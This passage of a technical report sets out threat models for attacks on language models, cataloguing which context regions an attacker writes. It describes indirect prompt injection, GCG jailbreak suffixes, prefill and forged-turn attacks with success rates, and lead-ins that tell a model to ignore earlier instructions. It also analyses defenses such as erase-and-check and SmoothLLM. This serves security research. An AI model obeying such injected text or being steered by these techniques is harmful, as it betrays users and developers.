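# Specifying What an Attacker Controls in a Language Model's Context

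## The parts of a context and who can write them

A large language model is a program that reads a sequence of text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context is the whole sequence it reads before its next output. In a simple chatbot, the context holds little more than the conversation. In a current application, several parties write it: the company that runs the model, the developer who built the application, the person using it, and whoever wrote the emails, web pages and files that the application fetches. A region is a part of the context with a single source, and its writer is whoever can put or change text there.

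Any of these writers may be hostile. Security research on language models therefore starts from a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and of what the defender controls. An important part of it is which regions of the context the attacker can write. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, spell out their threat model because, in their view, disputes over whether a defense works are often disputes over the threat model.

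### From a list of messages to one sequence

A developer's program usually sends the model a list of messages, each with a role and some content. System messages give directions on how the model should behave, user messages make requests, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. Many systems add a tool role for the output of programs such as a search engine or a calendar.

A chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules that comes with the model, then flattens the list. For each message, the template typically writes an opening marker, the name of the role, the content and a closing marker. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library for running models, states that "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". After the last message, the template usually adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model continues the text,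 and the most likely continuation after that marker is a reply. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may go on writing the user's message. A program can also supply the first words of the reply and let the model continue from there, which is called prefill. The opening of the reply is then also a region with its own writer.

Tool definitions, which describe the programs that a model may call, must also reach the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the company's interface builds one system prompt from a general sentence about tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration, in that order. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* puts the text that the company adds at 286 tokens, not counting the tool definitions. The resulting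 system prompt has at least two writers, Anthropic and the developer, and a third if the developer installs a tool that somebody else described.

When the model calls a tool, the application runs it, appends the result as a new message and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An agent is a system that works through a task by making many such calls, so it accumulates observations, the text it receives from tools, files and web pages. The developer's program pastes retrieved documents into a user or system message, or returns them as a tool result, since they have no role of their own among those listed above.

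Stored memory adds text from earlier sessions to the context. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes two kinds. One is a file of instructions that people write and often share through a project's repository. The other is a set of notes that the model writes for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation. A sentence added to the notes on Monday is part of the context on Friday, when nobody may remember which web page or remark it came from.

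### Why a role marker is not a barrier

If the markers were ordinary characters, anyone who could get text into a tool result could close the tool message early and open a counterfeit user message. Modern templates guard against this with special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template can insert. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that if somebody types the same characters into a message, the software breaks them up into ordinary text tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose developers switched to special tokens for tool output. They had previously enclosed tool results in plain brackets, which they could not reliably identify at the token level because brackets merge with other characters into hundreds of different vocabulary entries.

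The sequence contains a dependable record of which message each word came from. Edelman and colleagues point out that a very small network could use it by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name that follows. But ordinary training doesn't particularly favor this rule, because cruder ones, such as assuming that short commands come from users and structured data from tools, work almost as well on ordinary conversations. Experiments show that models do confuse roles.

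Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, put the difficulty in algebra. They join trusted instructions and untrusted observations into one input and represent it by a matrix E, with one row of numbers per token. An attention layer, the component through which tokens influence one another, computes

A = softmax(E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ / √d)

where training has fixed the weights W_Q and W_K, and d is a scaling constant. The entry of A in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. Take the rows for trusted text and the columns for untrusted text, and the resulting block measures how strongly the untrusted text feeds into the model's reading of the trusted text. A boundary marker adds a few rows to E. It does not force any entry of that block to zero. Softmax does not do so either, since it assigns a positive weight to every token within view, and the reply, which comes last, has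 the entire context in view.

Training can still teach a model to give some regions little authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in system messages above those in developer messages, and those in developer messages above those in user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI restated the principle in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026, and none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for the August 18, 2026 revision concerns the roles. However, the ranking is a target for training, and OpenAI says in the 2025 text that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

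### A role is not a writer

A message's role doesn't always identify its writer, so "the attacker controls the user message" does not fully specify what the attacker controls. The *Model Spec* defines a role as the source of a message, but its user role covers input from end users and also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers may also send assistant messages that the model never produced. In the Claude interface, a tool result is returned inside a message with the user role, as the code examples in Anthropic's guide to tool use show. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) offers a notation with a separate marker for structured tool results, but it also lists observations and tool results under the user marker, along with external input.

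Claude Code's instruction file also reaches the model as a user message, after the system prompt, although a colleague may have written it. Anthropic has the program ask for approval before this file imports others from outside the working directory, to protect users from what other people commit to a shared project. "The user message" can therefore mean the user's own words, a colleague's standing instructions, or a web page that a tool has fetched.

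Regions also come and go between models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that different model families write the same role with entirely different token sequences. Some lack a role altogether. The experimenters behind *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gave a safety-minded system prompt to a Llama and a Qwen model but ran their attacks on Gemma-2-9B without one, because Gemma's template has no system role. The assumption that an attacker cannot touch the system prompt protects nothing in that third model. The template in *Apertus 1.5* deals with a neighboring problem: when a conversation has no system message, it writes an explicit empty system block, so that no text under the user's control can occupy the slot. (The released version fills the slot with a short default prompt.)

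### The attack families

Early work on attacks through text assumed that the attacker was the user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text it should treat as data. In the direct form, the user also supplies that text. For example, a user might give a translation service a passage that contains a command to disclose the service's system prompt.

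Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which someone other than the user prompts the model. These attacks became possible when applications began to feed search results and emails to models. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text, called the payload, and the user is the victim. Greshake and colleagues sorted the routes by how the text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to fetch, or email it to an assistant that processes the inbox. A small first instruction can also make the model fetch a larger payload from elsewhere. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications built on GPT-4. This kind of attacker is now the usual one for agents. The threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard in 2026 has an attacker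 who controls the content of at least one untrusted channel. Untrusted channels include retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, email, the output of other agents and stored memory.

Retrieval poisoning means planting documents in a collection so that a search step brings them into the context. It overlaps with indirect injection, and Greshake and colleagues already mention poisoning the files that a model retrieves. It differs in that the planted document must appear in the search results to have any effect, and it doesn't need to contain an instruction, since a false statement is enough if the attacker wants a false answer.

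These names don't reliably identify who wrote the text. Greshake and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to users who get around content restrictions, which is jailbreaking under the definition above. Narisetty and colleagues separate direct from indirect injection by whether the text arrives in the user's turn or in content that the agent consumes while working. Greshake and colleagues describe a case in which a user copies a passage from a web page and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing that the page's owner has inserted an instruction. This injection is direct if classified by where the text arrives, but indirect if classified by who wrote it and who the victim is. A defense that trusts everything in the user's turn fails in this case, even if it screens web pages well.

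### Goal, knowledge, capability

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is the outcome that counts as success, such as a forbidden answer, a leaked password or a payment. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's weights, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Capability is what the attacker can change.

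Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that existing schemes for restricting agents are hard to compare because they lack a shared formal foundation, and they propose one in the style of cryptography. They define an attacker by capabilities that are each either granted or withheld, including seeing the model, tampering with training data, and changing what the model receives when it runs. The last capability covers both an attacker who edits the system prompt and one who can alter only some of the user's data. This may be fine-grained enough for a general theory, but it is too coarse for comparing two experiments, since nearly all the differences between the attack families fall within that one capability. The rest of this report considers only the attacker's control over the context.

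The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, so measuring it requires a definition of success. Alpay and Alpay check whether the output contains an exact string, such as a planted secret or the name of a forbidden action. This test is unambiguous, but they acknowledge that it misses paraphrased secrets. They also run each case with a harmless document in place of the hostile one and subtract the rate at which the string still appears.

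Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with a defense in place. It should accompany every attack success rate, because a system that refuses everything is never successfully attacked. According to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent defended by CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool call, completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

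An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense being tested. Narisetty and colleagues tried one on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about permitted actions. On AgentDojo, with a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their hand-made adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it comes from one attack template and one weak model. Earlier defenses that tried to recognize or resist malicious text also had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of a group of twelve.

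### Four entries for each region

Four entries are enough to describe control over a region:

region: (writer; operation; budget; positions)

The operation is whether the writer can append, insert, replace a part, or write everything in a region. A guest who reviews a hotel appends to a page that the hotel's owner can write in full. The budget is how much the writer can add, in tokens, passages or documents. The positions are where the text can appear within the region and, if the writer can influence it, within the context. An attacker's control pattern is the collection of these entries for every region the attacker can write. A complete threat model also includes other things, such as the attacker's goal and knowledge, but these four entries are the easiest to leave out.

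Suppose an email assistant receives a request to summarize the morning's mail and deal with anything urgent. Its context holds 3,500 tokens, not counting the template's markers and any text from the model's provider.

| Region | Writer | Operation | Budget in tokens | Share of context | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Write all | 600 | 17.1% | Start of the context |
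| Tool definitions | Developer | Write all | 1,200 | 34.3% | After the system prompt |
| Stored memory | The model, in earlier sessions | Append | 150 | 4.3% | Before the request |
| User's turn | User | Write all | 50 | 1.4% | After the memory |
| Five emails | Five senders, one email each | Write all | 300 each | 8.6% each | Five slots, newest first |

The user has written one token in seventy, and a stranger who sent one of the emails has written six times as much. These shares show how much room each writer has, but they don't measure influence, since the user's 50-token request determines what the assistant does with the rest. The shares also depend on details that are easy to leave out. If the assistant does not cut emails off at 300 tokens, the sender controls the length, and a single email of 3,000 tokens would fill 48% of the context. If one person sent all five emails, that person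 has written 43% of the context, even with each email limited to 300 tokens. Because the newest email comes first, a sender can also roughly choose an email's position by choosing when to send it.

We can now specify exactly two attackers whose patterns have no tokens in common. The hostile user has the pattern {user's turn: (user; write all; 50 tokens; anywhere in the turn)} and wants the assistant to compose a phishing message, which the assistant's developer forbids. The hostile sender has the pattern {one email: (sender; write all; 300 tokens; anywhere in the email, in one of five slots)} and wants the assistant to forward the user's mail to an outside address.

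Suppose one team builds a request filter, a classifier that blocks forbidden requests in the user's turn. The team tries 200 hostile requests, and none gets through. Another team builds a send lock, which lets the assistant send mail only to people named in the user's turn. This team plants forwarding instructions in 200 emails, and no mail leaves. Both teams test the same assistant with the same model, and both report an attack success rate of 0%.

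Neither figure holds against the other attacker. The request filter does not process emails, so it gives the assistant no protection against the hostile sender. The send lock takes the user's turn as the authority on who may receive mail, so a user who asks for a phishing message to a named colleague gets it written and delivered. Both defenses also block some legitimate requests. The filter will occasionally refuse an innocent one, and the lock stops the assistant from answering "whoever asked about Tuesday" because that request names nobody. Running both defenses together would stop the two attacks that the teams tried, but not an instruction in a passage that the user pastes from a web page, if the instruction passes the filter and names its own recipient. Even against the hostile sender, the lock's 0% applies to only one goal. The lock would not stop a payload that makes the assistant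 misreport what another email says, because that involves no sending.

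## Stating control over the user's turn and the reply in jailbreak work

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, but different users can write very different parts of the context. The user may be typing into a chat window, calling the model as a customer through its API (the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model), or running the model at home from downloaded weights. Researchers also place limits on their attackers that no real user faces, usually to make an experiment cleaner or a proof possible.

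Anyone who designs a jailbreak experiment has to decide whether the attacker writes the whole user's turn or only adds something to a fixed request, and whether there is one turn or several. They also have to decide whether the attacker can write each of three other parts of the context: the system prompt, invented earlier replies presented to the model as its own, and the opening of the model's next reply. In practice these decisions depend mostly on how the attacker reaches the model.

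| Power | Chat user | API customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole user's turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue over several turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the system prompt | Normally no | Yes, apart from text the provider adds | Yes |
| Invent earlier replies | Normally no | Yes, where the customer sends the history | Yes |
| Write the opening of the reply | Normally no | Depends on the provider and the model | Yes |
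| Write the template's own markers | No | No | Yes |

The chat user's column includes the word "normally" because a developer can pass the API customer's powers on to the user, sometimes by accident. For example, a website that keeps the conversation in the user's browser and sends it back with each message lets the user edit the earlier replies. The holder of open weights has every power in the table because they run the software that assembles the sequence. The API customer is usually the trusted developer in prompt injection work but may be the attacker in jailbreak work.

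### A suffix added to a fixed request

Much of the early work on automated jailbreaks gave the attacker far less control than the first row of the table does. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) kept a harmful request fixed and searched for a string to append to it. The search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), calculates which token replacements in the string would make the model more likely to comply, tries a batch, keeps the best and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) reports that suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5, whose weights the attackers did not have.

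As an entry in a control pattern, this is

user's turn: (user; append; 20 tokens; end of the turn)

The restriction suits an experimenter. The request stays the same, so any change in the model's behavior must come from the suffix, and the same suffix can be used with many requests and several models. But the restriction applies only to the search program, and a person typing in a chat window can also rewrite the request or add text before it.

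Defenses against the suffix nevertheless relied on properties that GCG's suffixes happened to share. Perplexity filters relied on their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a reference model. In a measurement cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) in *Breaking the Assumptions*, nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000. SmoothLLM relied on the suffixes no longer working once some of their characters changed. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the method, reports that altering 10% of a suffix's characters, by insertion or in one contiguous patch, brought the attack's success rate below 1%.

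Erase-and-check, the defense that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies only on where the suffix is and how long it can be. They defined the attacker's control as a formal set, so readers can see exactly what the guarantee needs.

### Erase-and-check

The defense consists of a safety filter, which labels a text as harmful or safe, and a procedure for deciding which texts to show it. Let P be a harmful request, α the tokens that the attacker adds, and |α| their number. In suffix mode the attacker can produce any member of the set

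SuffixTM(P, l) = { P + α : |α| ≤ l }

where l is the budget and + means joining two sequences. The defender picks a maximum erase length d. When a prompt arrives, the procedure shows the filter the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter calls any of these texts harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

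The guarantee follows almost at once. Suppose the attacker submits P + α, and α has 13 tokens. The procedure doesn't know that, but after removing 13 tokens it has P in its hands, exactly as it was before the attack. If the filter recognizes P as harmful, the procedure rejects the attack too, whatever the 13 tokens were and however the attacker found them. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and averaging over a set of harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues obtain

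E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)] for every α with |α| ≤ d

The right-hand side contains no attack, so certifying the defense only required running the filter on unmodified harmful requests. Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, served as the filter and recognized 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues had used. If d is 20, the defense therefore detects at least 92% of these requests, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens is attached.

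A safe prompt has to pass every check, so each additional check gives the filter another chance to reject it by mistake. At an erase length of 20, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of 520 safe prompts. DistilBERT, a smaller classifier trained for this job, recognized all 120 harmful test requests and accepted 98% of the safe ones.

Kumar and colleagues also define two more generous grants. In insertion mode the attacker can put one unbroken block anywhere in the request, so the defense must try removing every block of up to d tokens. In infusion mode the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout the request, and the defense must try removing every subset of up to d tokens. The same argument covers both, because one of the removals always leaves P. What changes is the number of removals. For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, and an erase length of 20, the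 filter must examine the following number of texts in addition to the prompt itself:

| Mode | Attacker's entry for the user's turn | Calculation | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Append; 20 tokens; end | One for each length from 1 to 20 | 20 |
| Insertion | Insert one block; 20 tokens; anywhere | 100 + 99 + … + 81 | 1,810 |
| Infusion | Insert single tokens; 20 tokens; anywhere | C(100,1) + C(100,2) + … + C(100,20) | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

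Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of 100. Every row has the same budget of 20 tokens, but the permitted positions differ, which is enough to take the defense from trivial to impractical. At a billion checks per second, the last row would take about 22,000 years. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested infusion with far smaller budgets. With DistilBERT and at most six erased tokens, a single prompt took 28 seconds. In insertion mode, they could not raise the Llama 2 filter's erase length above 12 without serious losses in accuracy and speed.

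In all three modes, the attacker cannot change a word of P. Kumar and colleagues say so, and they suggest that later work study certificates that allow changes to P. A user who rewrites the whole request has the entry (user; write all; no stated limit; anywhere). There may then be no P for the procedure to uncover, and the theorem does not apply.

### What later certificates assume

SmoothLLM has a certificate as well, and it depends on a stronger claim about the suffix. Its designers called a suffix k-unstable if the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it rarely holds. Success falls off gradually as more characters change and does not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with random character swaps, they fitted the curve

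success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

whose last term leaves 1.3% of attacks working however many characters change. They therefore replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". With ε at 5%, the curve gives k = 6. Their example is a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt means changing 24 characters, of which ten fall in the suffix on average, so most copies pass the threshold of six.

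Kumarappan and Mehrotra relax the assumption about how the suffix breaks, which makes the certificate more realistic. They still assume that the prompt consists of a fixed goal and a suffix that the attacker writes.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give the attacker more control. They divide the input into a structural part (the system prompt, chat template and delimiters) and a semantic part (the query). The attacker can substitute, insert or delete up to R tokens anywhere in the query but cannot change the structural part. The defense runs the model many times, each time hiding a random selection of the query's tokens, and takes a majority vote. They report that on Llama-3 it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, with utility at 94.1%.

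They also assume that the attacker has the model's weights. This is consistent with a template the attacker can't change only if the attacker studies a copy of an open model and then attacks somebody else's deployment of it. Someone attacking their own copy can change the template too.

A more basic problem is that the certificate's condition is too weak. The algorithm certifies R edits when p_A − p_B > 1 − 2·P₀, where p_A and p_B are the shares of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and P₀ is the probability that a sample contains none of the edited tokens. Suppose each sample keeps half of the query and the model refuses on 60% of samples. For one edit, P₀ is 0.5, so the condition becomes 0.2 > 0 and the algorithm certifies the refusal. But the edited token appears in half of the samples. If all of those were refusals and the edit turns them into compliance, refusals drop to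 10% and the vote flips. A valid condition would have 2 − 2·P₀ on the right. This error affects the guarantee but not the measured success rates.

### The whole turn, and several turns

Pratap and colleagues tested six of these defenses against a user who can write everything, using six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, read as ordinary language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Such prompts have no suffix to erase and are not statistically unusual, and changing a few characters does not alter their meaning.

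Before running the tests, they wrote down the results they expected from each defense if its assumption failed. For erase-and-check, they predicted that erasing more text would make no difference. As predicted, the average attack success rate was 13.16% with erasure limits of 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.33% for the undefended models. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 evaluation records.

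The comparison between defenses deserves less weight. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defense, so nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without the perplexity filter and 11% with it, even though the filter blocked nothing. That 13-point difference must come from chance or from the test setup, which makes it a measure of noise. Pratap and colleagues say SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe because its compliance rate rose from 24% to 38%, but that change is about the same size.

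They also tried four-turn conversations in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average, and 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 32B, which had refused every single-turn prompt. The prompts were different from the single-turn ones, and a monitor read the whole conversation after each turn, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed to the extra turns alone. The monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of the successful attacks. In these conversations the attacker writes only the user's messages, but influences the model's replies and can read each one before composing the next question.

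Most jailbreak benchmarks leave this out, and the good ones say so. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October by an industry consortium, describe an attacker who submits a single prompt and sees the response. The attacker has no access to weights, system prompts or internal mechanisms, and there is no conversation. They also exclude tools, images and tampering with training. In the notation used here, the pattern is

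{user's turn: (user; write all; length not stated; a single turn with no history)}

The benchmark takes 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, and sends each one to a system first unchanged and then in one or more versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Across eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the unchanged requests to 18.65% on the jailbreaks. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three systems of up to 31 billion parameters, but three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the unchanged requests. Maple and colleagues leave open whether those three are robust, failed to interpret the rewritten prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks.

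This threat model is an odd match for the eight open-weight systems. The benchmark treats each as a hosted service that the attacker can reach only through its prompt, but anyone can download the weights and gain every power in the table above. The 18.65% is therefore an estimate for an attacker using a chat service built on one of these models, not for one who has the weights.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense and is equally clear about its limits. It states that the adversary acts only through the user input interface, and it excludes prompt injection through retrieved documents, tools and agent environments. The defense rebuilds each request from a structured summary and looks for content lost in the process, while a second check examines the original request directly. On one standard set of jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate of attacks made through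 user input from 29.3% to 10.0%. The defense examines only the incoming prompt, which implies that it would not check a reply that somebody else has begun.

### Earlier replies that the model did not write

Suppose a conversation contains a system prompt s, a user message u₁, a reply a₁ and a second user message u₂. Normally the model samples a₁ from its distribution given s and u₁. An attacker who can forge turns chooses a₁ freely, and the model then answers u₂ as if it had generated a₁. This adds the entry (user; write all; any length; any earlier turn) for an assistant message to the control pattern.

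Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, separate this from prefill, although in both cases the attacker writes text that is presented as the model's own. They call it a prefilled turn when the attacker writes complete earlier replies, and a prefilled response when the attacker writes the start of the current reply. They regard the prefilled turn as the weaker attack, which is plausible because the model still begins its new reply itself and can retract the earlier ones.

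Most API customers can forge turns because they supply the conversation history. According to an Anthropic support article, API users resend the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with every exchange. Anthropic has begun to restrict changes to this material for its recent models. *Preserved thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, describes thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning that the customer returns with the conversation. Each block is valid only with the system prompt, tool definitions and messages that preceded it. If the customer has changed any of these, the API rejects the request or drops the block, depending on a setting.

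The check covers the connection between a thinking block and the text before it, and doesn't prove that the model wrote the replies in its history. A customer can change the text and leave the blocks out or have the API drop them, and the model then works from the altered text without its old reasoning. The documentation also explains how to include a turn from another company's model as plain text and tool calls.

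A server can instead store the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2, 2026 announce message threads, a trial feature in which the API keeps the history and each later request contains only new messages. Because the customer decides whether to use a thread, the feature doesn't reduce what a hostile customer controls. It may help an honest customer whose application would otherwise accept a history from the user's browser.

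### The opening of the reply

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine give a formal definition of prefill in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). A model M that has received the request x normally draws each token of its reply from a distribution that depends on the request and on the reply so far:

y_t ~ P_M( · | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k. The model takes over at the next one:

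y_{k+1} ~ P_M( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k)

An attacker who writes the start of the reply doesn't need to change the request. Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Here the attacker has replaced that beginning, so the model continues from what appears to be an agreement to help.

An older page of Anthropic's documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefill to customers for skipping introductions, enforcing an output format and keeping the model in character during role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills the reply now returns an error, as it already did on Fable 5.1. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a software library,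 dates the change to version 4.6 and applies it to Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well. OpenAI's API did not offer prefill in 2025, when Li and colleagues compared the two companies. Struppek and colleagues write that several providers' APIs support it, without naming them. In late 2026, a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore probably cannot prefill the reply, at least on current models, while a customer of another company may well be able to. A threat model should name the interface and the model version, because "API access" no longer establishes whether the attacker can prefill the reply.

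Agno's fix can also mislead testers. When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model does not support prefill, the library adds a user message after it, so the intended opening of the reply becomes a complete earlier reply. A tester who ran a prefill attack through Agno would then be measuring the effect of a forged turn, and could not conclude anything about prefill from a low success rate.

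Providers cannot withdraw prefilling from open-weight models, because users can run these models without the provider's interface. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models from six providers on 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 strategies for writing the opening of the reply and generated five variants of each, giving 115 attempts per request. For comparison, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill. A response counted as a success only if two automated judges agreed that it gave substantial help.

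The best single strategy succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the six large recent models tested and 74% of the time on GLM-4.7, while Qwen3-Next Thinking was clearly more resistant. When a request counted as successful if any of the 115 attempts worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all models and about 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The prefill does not account for all of this, since DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries without one. Attackers with the same control can also have very different success rates, since a prefill with a generic expression of willingness worked in only 19.6% of cases on average, while the best strategy averaged 73.7%.

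Reasoning models write a section of reasoning before the final answer, and an attacker may be able to write the opening of either one. "The attacker can prefill the reply" covers both cases, so the positions entry has to say which section is meant. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, openings placed in the reasoning section succeeded on 25% of requests even when the attacker could try them all. When the attacker left the reasoning section empty and wrote the opening of the final answer, the figure was at least 99%. The 25% also depended on which openings were tried, since one that imitated the model's own way of reasoning about safety reached 92.2%. Several other models wrote the harmful material in the reasoning section and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable if the attacker can read the reasoning. They did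 not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and the requests were fairly general, so the rates are a better measure of willingness to help than of actual danger.

### Why tests on the user's turn do not carry over

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internal states of small open models to see what a prefill changes. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, prefilling the reply with a short affirmative opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether the request was harmful. The requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975, and those it had refused without a prefill scored 0.966, so the internal state indicated harm in both cases. The prefill could not have changed that state, because a language model processes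 its context from left to right and computes the state at the end of the prompt before it reaches the reply.

Prefill doesn't change the decision of a filter that reads only the user's turn, so if the filter blocks a plain harmful request, it also blocks the same request with a prefill attached. But tests on the user's turn measure the filter and the model together, and prefill does affect the model, so the filter's consistency is not a reason to trust those tests.

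Consider again the email assistant's request filter, against which none of 200 hostile requests succeeded. Suppose the filter blocked 150 of them and the model refused the other 50. If the developer now lets users write the opening of the reply, perhaps so they can choose a format, and a prefill overcomes every refusal, then 50 requests succeed and the attack success rate is 25%. If the filter had blocked only 20 and the model had refused 180, the original result would still have been 0%, but the rate with prefill would be 90%. The 0% result is compatible with any rate with prefill from 0% to 100%, because the test never varied the opening of the reply.

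Against a prefilled reply, defenses that alter the prompt and leave the decision to the model are weaker than a filter. SmoothLLM scrambles characters in copies of the request and relies on the model to refuse most of them. If every copy's reply starts with the same compliant opening, the scrambling doesn't remove it. A person who has downloaded the model doesn't have to run a filter or a vote, so the only defense against that attacker is the 50 or 180 refusals, which the prefill targets.

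## Stating control over a data field in prompt injection work

The simplest application exposed to prompt injection sends the model one prompt with two parts. An honest developer or user writes an instruction, such as a question about whether a job applicant has enough experience. The program then attaches text for the model to process, such as the applicant's résumé, and the writer of that text may be dishonest.

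This attacker has a single entry in the control pattern:

data field: (third party; operation; budget; positions)

Published threat models nearly always name the writer. Readers often have to infer the other three values from the experiments, even though several well-known defenses work only for some of those values.

### Target task and injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave a definition that *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls a common abstraction for building and evaluating attacks. A task consists of an instruction s and data x. The user wants the model to perform the target task, with instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The attacker wants it to perform the injected task, with instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. Without an attack, the model receives sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ, where ⊕ joins two strings. An attack A replaces the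 data with

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

and succeeds if the model, given sᵗ ⊕ x̃, performs the injected task instead of the target task.

The definition settles which region the attacker writes, since sᵗ stays out of reach. It leaves the operation, budget and positions open because A can be any function. An attack may discard the honest data, put the payload first, or fill the field with copies of it. But the five attacks that Liu, Jia and colleagues tested all have the same, much narrower form:

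x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ (optional lead-in) ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

The lead-in to the payload is a separator such as a line break, a false report that the first task is finished, text that tells the model to ignore the earlier instruction, or all three. The original text stays intact and the payload comes last, so the tested entry is (third party; append; length not stated; end of the field).

Scores on Liu, Jia and colleagues' main measure should also be compared with care, because they reflect how well the model performs the injected task and are therefore limited by the model's own ability. Across pairings of seven tasks, their combined attack scored about 0.75 on average against GPT-4, but only about 0.4 when the injected task was summarization. GPT-4 scored 0.41 when asked directly for the same summaries, so the attack had succeeded almost completely. They therefore also report how closely the output matches the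 model's answer to the injected task alone, which for summarization was about 0.8.

### Adding to honest text or owning the field

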